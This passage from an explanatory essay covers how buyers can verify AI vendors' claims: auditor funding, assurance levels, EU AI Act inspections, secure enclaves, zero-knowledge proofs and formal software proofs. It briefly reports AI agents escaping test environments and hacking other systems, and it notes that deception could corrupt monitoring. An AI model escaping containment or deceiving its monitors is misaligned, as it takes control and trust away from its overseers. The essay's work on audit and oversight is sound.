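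Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%. The AI industry may be too small for such a limit. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, all paying the same amount, would get 16.7% of its income from each.

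Changing who pays the auditors would address the problem more directly. Insurers could pay them, or a regulator could collect a levy and assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well they work.

The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once,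 it cannot show how much of the gain came from the change in payment alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so an AI auditor who wants to please the vendor has more room to interpret results generously.

### How much an auditor sees

"Audited" can mean that someone spent three weeks sending prompts to a model, or that a team spent years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that customers know which kind of audit was done. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

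| Level | What the auditor sees | Estimated cost | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of the model through a testing interface, some internal documents, a few staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Staff who do not follow the written policy; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and test logs, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Faults in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
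| AAL-3 | Everything, including the weights, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable and described it as the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies invested in it, and that AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

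For a buyer, the largest step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's claims about itself on trust, so part of the result is still the company's attestation, repeated under a more respected name. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers receive. The auditor can also check many model card claims that need inside access, such as OpenAI's claim that it wrote some of its alignment tests after training the model.

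How much a sample reveals depends on its size. Suppose a developer reports 50 test results, five of which are false, and the auditor reruns ten at random. The chance that all five false results escape the sample is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

so the auditor has a 69% chance of finding at least one. Rerunning 20 raises that to 93%. If the developer chooses which tests the auditor repeats, the chance may be zero.

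The auditor's wording also needs careful reading. One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that in three weeks of testing the auditor "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Like a clean accessibility scan, this result's value depends on whether the testing would have found the ability if it were there. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated prompting brings out.

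Audits also go out of date, as accessibility reports do. Under the proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when any of them changed. Nobody has yet agreed how much a model must change before its certificate lapses.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so they stand to gain if governments require more of them. Even so, they are frank about the limits of current practice. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models, whereas the Pentagon found that even 1,100 assessors were too few for its certification programme. They also report that outsiders seldom confirm specific claims at present, partly because developers' claims are too vague to confirm.

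Many of the small firms that fill in AI FactSheets for cities would be unable to afford even the lowest level. But one audit of a large model could serve every firm that builds on it, if the developer let them see the report. Each firm would still have to test what it added.

### Official inspection in the European Union

A private auditor sees only what the contract allows, while an official inspector can have a legal right to see more. The vendor also cannot replace an official inspector who finds fault.

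The European Union has created such a right for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 provides a Model Documentation Form. The developer enters the model's name, release date and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence and its acceptable uses. Other fields cover the training process, where the data came from and how the developer obtained it, and the computing power and energy used. The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the files. Neither the AI FactSheet nor the American OMB's minimum includes this field.

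The form marks who may see each answer. Some answers are for companies that build the model into their own products. Others are only for the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, or for national authorities, and only on request. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, since a developer can tell an official what it would not tell a competitor. The form does little for a public body that only uses a finished chatbot, because the Act gives such a customer no right to see it. Most of the form also concerns how the developer made the model rather than how well it performs.

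Developers can refuse to use the form. Meta did not sign the code, and the Chinese developers had not signed it when Brundage and colleagues wrote. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the form. These companies must meet the Act's documentation requirements in some other way.

A completed form still contains the developer's own claims. But the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, and Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk across the whole EU market. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a testing interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access or breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever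 is higher.

The first reported uses of the Commission's powers concern containment rather than documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. On December 4 Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. Questions and investigations fall short of an evaluation, and there is no public example yet of the Commission testing a model under Article 92.

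An official evaluation would give buyers strong evidence if the Commission published it, but it would be meant to establish whether a developer had obeyed EU law. An agency in Ohio might learn from it that the developer had properly assessed the risk of cyberattacks, without learning how often the model misreads a tax form. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee a good inspection, as the New York figures of 1 and 17 show.

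### Proving a score with secure hardware

Auditors and inspectors need access because developers will not publish their weights, and the buyer then has to trust the person who got in. Cryptography offers a way to prove that a particular model achieved a particular score while keeping the weights secret. The simpler version relies on a special feature of some computer chips, a secure enclave, which encrypts the data it is working on so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A test would run as follows:

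1. The developer puts the model's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. The developer publishes it.
2. The buyer or an auditor writes the test program, which both sides can inspect, and encrypts the questions so that only the enclave can read them.
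3. The enclave loads the program, the weights and the questions. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program, and the program takes one of the weights.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and calculates the score.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
6. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

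The weights stay hidden from the buyer, and the questions from the developer. Hiding the questions is useful for the secret government tests that vendors objected to, because officials would no longer have to send fresh questions through a system the vendor can read.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that running language models in this protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and the slowdown nearly vanished for large models and long texts. Actual use lags well behind what the hardware can do. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips for an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

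The buyer still has to trust the chip. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach equipment costing less than $1,000 to its memory and extract the keys that sign such statements. A developer that runs the test in its own building has that access. Running the test in a data centre that neither side controls would reduce the risk.

### Proving a score with mathematics

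A zero-knowledge proof does not need the special chip. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that a model with a given fingerprint gave a certain answer.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a vendor says that table C is the product of tables A and B. The buyer could pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. Take these small tables, with an error of 1 in the last entry of C:

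| A | B | Vendor's C | True product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 5, 6 / 7, 8 | 19, 22 / 43, 51 | 19, 22 / 43, 50 |

If r is (1, 3), then B × r is (23, 31) and A × (B × r) is (85, 193). But the vendor's C × r is (85, 196), so the buyer has caught the error without multiplying A by B. The buyer would miss the error only if the second number in r were zero. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps and the check takes about 300 million.

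In this example the buyer can see all the numbers. A zero-knowledge system uses more elaborate checks of the same kind on numbers that stay hidden:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works like the fingerprint above.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations.
3. The developer runs the model on a test question and records every intermediate number.
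4. From these the software produces a short proof that the hidden numbers satisfy all the equations and match the commitment. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.
5. The developer does this for every question, then proves that the score is the correct count of right answers.

Producing the proofs is slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (its weights) in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would need 250 hours of computing, or two and a half hours on 100 machines. That is feasible for an important test, but it would be much harder for the largest commercial models, which have far more parameters, and for tests of agents that work on one task for hours. An enclave would add only minutes to the same test, so for now it is the more practical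 choice for anyone willing to trust its manufacturer.

### What a proved score leaves open

Both methods prove that a calculation took place as described. The proof is still valid even if the questions are poor, the answer key is wrong or the model saw the test during training. A developer could also run 27 versions in private and prove the score of the best one. The buyer can prevent that by making the developer publish the model's fingerprint before the buyer chooses fresh questions.

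It is harder to establish that the agency's staff are using the model that earned the score. An agency that receives the weights and runs them on its own computers can calculate the fingerprint. But most agencies use the model over the internet, so the vendor could prove a score for one model and supply a cheaper one. A vendor using secure hardware could also run the live service in an enclave, and the agency's software could check the fingerprint each time it connected. Zero-knowledge proofs would require the vendor to prove every answer, and few people would wait 15 minutes for the answer to a simple question.

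An easier method is to watch how the service behaves. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool that looks for changes in a model's pattern of responses. A change is a good reason to repeat the tests. A constant pattern is weaker evidence than a matching fingerprint, because two versions could respond alike on the sampled prompts and differ elsewhere. But a fingerprint of the weights stays the same if the vendor adds an instruction to the system prompt, such as one to avoid criticizing the government, so the proof has to cover the whole deployed system.

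### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Some claims can be proved mathematically, without testing a sample of questions. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the proofs, and the project took a few weeks. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

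The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since even a 100-byte file can have more than 10^240 different contents. Claude instead proved that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such programs, each compiled for RISC-V processors and running as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system.

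Nobody has to trust Claude, because the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, a small, long-established program, checked every step and would reject a false proof no matter who wrote it. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the code that needed no changes and has invited others to check them. A sceptical customer can therefore verify the claim on its own computer, as it could with a zero-knowledge proof.

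However, the claim is narrow. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries before completing the proofs, so a customer running the unpatched code does not have the guarantee. Most servers do not use RISC-V processors. A library can also be wrong without crashing, so an image library that turned every photograph into a blank white square would still satisfy the property.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is hard to dispute. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things. A buyer who hears it should ask exactly which property was proved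 and under what assumptions.

A computer can check whether a program "exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes". Nobody has written a comparable definition of a truthful or politically neutral answer, so neither Claude nor anyone else can prove that a product gives such answers. Correct behavior is easier to define for much of the ordinary software around a language model. If a vendor promises that a person reviews every rejected benefit application, a proof could in principle show that the software never sends a rejection without a staff member's recorded approval, but not that the staff member read the application.
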